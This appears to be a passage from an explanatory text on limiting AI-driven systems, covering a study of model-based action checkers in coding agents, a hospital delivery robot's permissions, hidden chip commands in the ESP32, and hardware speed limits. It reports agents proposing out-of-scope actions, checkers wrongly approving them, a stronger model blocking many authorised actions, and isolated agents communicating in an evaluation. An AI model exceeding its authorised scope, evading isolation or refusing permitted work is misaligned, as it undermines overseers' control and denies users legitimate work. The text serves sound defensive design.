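The baseline for Claude Code is higher here than in the first run because the checker, unlike a fixed rule, can decide differently on the same action. It approved 13 of the same 24 actions the first time, then 10 and 16 in repeats.

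The researchers also had nine models use the same procedure to check all 143 out-of-scope actions and a sample of 84 authorised ones. Scope statements cut wrongful approvals from 58 to 9 percent and wrongful blocks from 25 to 9 percent. Showing the models the tools' output as well cut wrongful approvals to 2 percent, but the output did not help without scope statements. A command to cancel job 512 doesn't show whose job it is, so a checker needs both the rule about ownership and the earlier output that names the owner.

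Using a stronger model did not reliably help either. In Claude Code, switching to Claude Opus 5.5 reduced wrongful approvals from ten of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to give a verdict whenever the procedure reached its second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of tests, the product blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions after the switch, up from 23.

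Scope statements did not prevent every mistake. In one run with them in place, Codex's checker approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. An integrator that wants an absolute limit should not let a model weigh it against other considerations.

Scope statements also changed what the agents attempted. When the agents repeated the 128 tasks with the statements included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Even if the tasks were independent, 128 runs without a failure would only put the upper bound on each agent's failure rate at about 2.3 percent.

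All the out-of-scope actions came from harmless requests, in a benchmark designed to leave the limits unclear. Yang and colleagues did not study attackers who learn from a checker's decisions. They also derived the scope statements from the reference answers, so the statements left nothing out. A real integrator might forget a rule, and the study doesn't show how well the checkers work when a scope statement is incomplete or wrong. The integrator of a delivery robot, though, has to write the robot's rules only once and can have the ward staff review them.

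### The robot's permissions

| Component | What the robot may do | Fixed limits | When a person must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-record connector | Look up a ward and bed | Patients with a box on board; read-only account | Never, because editing is unavailable |
| Messaging connector | Announce a delivery | Ward addresses; prewritten text; no attachments | Before sending to another ward |
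| Mobile base | Drive to a destination the model selects | Pharmacy and listed wards; 0.8 metres a second | Before entering any other area |
| Camera and microphone | Avoid obstacles and hear questions | No recordings kept or sent | Before a technician saves data for a repair |
| Arm | Put a sealed box on a counter | Marked delivery points; low force | Before releasing a medicine |

The most worrying combination in the original design was reading test results and emailing them outside the hospital. The new limits block both steps. The record connector returns no test results, and the messaging connector accepts neither free text nor outside addresses. Either limit would still work if an engineer made a mistake with the other. Noyan also proposes rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, which would help a product that needs both functions for different jobs.

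None of the limits in the table controls what the robot says aloud.

### Parts nobody mentioned

An integrator can write a table like this only for components it knows about. In February 2019, Google announced that Nest Secure, a home alarm system it had sold since 2017, would accept spoken commands. Many owners learned from the announcement that their alarm contained a microphone, which Google had left out of the technical specifications. Google called the omission an error and said the microphone had never been on and would work only if the owner enabled it.

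There was no evidence that anyone had used the microphone to listen to customers. But a software update was enough to activate it, and owners who hadn't known about it couldn't have considered whether they wanted a microphone in the bedroom. A hospital that had bought similar devices for its consulting rooms would have had the same problem.

Extra commands inside a chip are harder to find than a microphone, which someone who opens the case has a fair chance of spotting. In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that it had found 29 undocumented commands in the ESP32, a chip that provides wifi and Bluetooth. More than a billion devices contain one (Paganini, 2025, *Undocumented hidden feature found in Espressif ESP32 microchip*). Tarlogic found the commands by reverse engineering software published by Espressif, the chip's maker (Tarlogic, *ESP32 hidden HCI vendor commands,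 technical details and use cases*). Some of the commands could read and change the chip's memory or send unusual Bluetooth messages.

#### How serious was it?

Tarlogic first described the commands as a backdoor, and alarming news stories followed. Within days, Tarlogic (2025) said that "hidden feature" was a better term, but still warned that the commands could help someone tamper with devices before they reached customers. Espressif (2025) replied that the commands were debugging aids for developers and that nobody could trigger them over Bluetooth or the internet. Hackaday's *The ESP32 Bluetooth Backdoor That Wasn't* (2025) reported that security researcher Xeno Kovah considered much of the original claim exaggerated. heise online's *Undocumented commands tear security hole in ESP32 Bluetooth* reported that the official vulnerability entry rated the risk as medium, at 6.8 out of 10.

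How serious the hidden commands are depends largely on how the integrator uses the chip. Jain (2025), writing for Espressif in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, explains that most products run their own program on the ESP32. A program that could issue the hidden commands already has full control of the chip, so the commands give it no additional control. In a less common arrangement, a separate computer uses the ESP32 as its Bluetooth radio and sends it commands over a cable. The chip accepts any command it receives, so an attacker who took over the computer could also alter the chip.

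Espressif had an interest in playing the problem down, but its explanation is specific enough for an engineer to check. By that explanation, the ESP32 is much less dangerous than Log4Shell, which strangers could trigger by typing text. The robot's integrator would need to find out which arrangement its mobile base uses. If the base's main computer controls the chip over a cable, an intruder might hide changes on the chip that would remain after the computer's software was reinstalled.

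In May 2025, Espressif's *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (2025) announced software updates that disabled the debugging commands, along with documentation for the company's other special commands. Manufacturers had to build the updates into their own products, so a robot base already in a hospital would have kept the debugging commands until its maker sent out new software. An integrator still designing its product could instead have chosen one of Espressif's ESP32-C, ESP32-S or ESP32-H chips, which do not support those commands.

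### How easily someone can undo a limit

Suppose the mobile base has an unused Bluetooth radio and a motor that can drive it at 2 metres a second. The integrator could deal with each in several ways.

| Method | Bluetooth radio | Top speed | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Order a base without one | Fit a motor or gears that cannot go faster | Buy and install a new part |
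| Disconnection | Unplug the radio | Not possible without stopping the robot | Open the case and plug it back in |
| Fixed limiter | Add a key switch that cuts its power | Add a separate controller that cuts motor power above the limit | Get to the limiter and turn, replace or reprogram it |
| Software setting | Switch it off in a menu | Enter a lower limit in a menu | Change the setting, perhaps remotely |

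A software setting is the cheapest way to limit a component and the easiest to reverse. An attacker could change the setting from another country, but an accidental change is more likely. A technician might restore the factory settings during a repair, or an update might bring back the old default. However, some chips let a manufacturer permanently disable a function by burning out a tiny fuse, which is almost as good as leaving the function out.

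Removing the radio also has drawbacks. A base without one may be a special order, and the hospital couldn't start using Bluetooth later if it changed its mind. Unplugging the radio keeps that option open, but a repair technician who finds the loose cable may reconnect it. Labeling the cable and checking it after each repair would make this less likely.

Isolation needs testing because it can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another during an OpenAI evaluation.

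### A speed limit for the robot

When a language model directs a robot, the model should only be able to pick the destination, and the robot's base needs its own sensors and software for steering and braking. Rules about commands are not enough, because even a permitted command with a permitted destination, such as "Drive to ward 6", is dangerous if a patient has fallen in the corridor on the way. The command contains no information about the patient, so no check on its arguments can make it safe.

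Speed is a good thing to limit because the energy of a collision rises with its square. For a robot of mass *m* moving at speed *v*, the energy is

*E* = ½*mv*²

If the robot has a mass of 60 kilograms, its kinetic energy is ½ × 60 × 2² = 120 joules at 2 metres a second and ½ × 60 × 0.8² ≈ 19 joules at 0.8 metres a second. By cutting the speed by 60 percent, the integrator has cut the energy by 84 percent.

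The robot also stops sooner. If the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop from the higher speed and about 30 centimetres from the lower one. But a 200-metre trip would take a little over four minutes instead of under two. A hospital might accept that for routine deliveries and have a person carry urgent medicines.

Carrying 20 kilograms of medicines raises the robot's energy at 0.8 metres a second to about 26 joules, and it would have to slow to 0.69 metres a second to bring that back to 19. The integrator should therefore set the speed limit for a full robot. These figures also don't measure how badly a collision would hurt someone, which depends on the shape of the robot, the part of the body it hits and whether the person can move away. A slow robot can still crush a hand against a wall, so the motor's force needs a separate limit.

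The limit should be in a separate controller that measures wheel speed and cuts the power if the wheels turn too fast, like the safety bag in an industrial system. Neither the model nor the base's main software should be able to change the limit. Such a controller would also protect against the forgotten test command that overrides the base's own speed limit, even if nobody found the command. To test the controller, the integrator can raise the software limit to its maximum, order the base to drive at full speed, and measure how fast it goes. The integrator should repeat the test with a full load on the hospital's steepest ramp, where cutting the motor's power may not be enough and the controller may have to apply the brakes.
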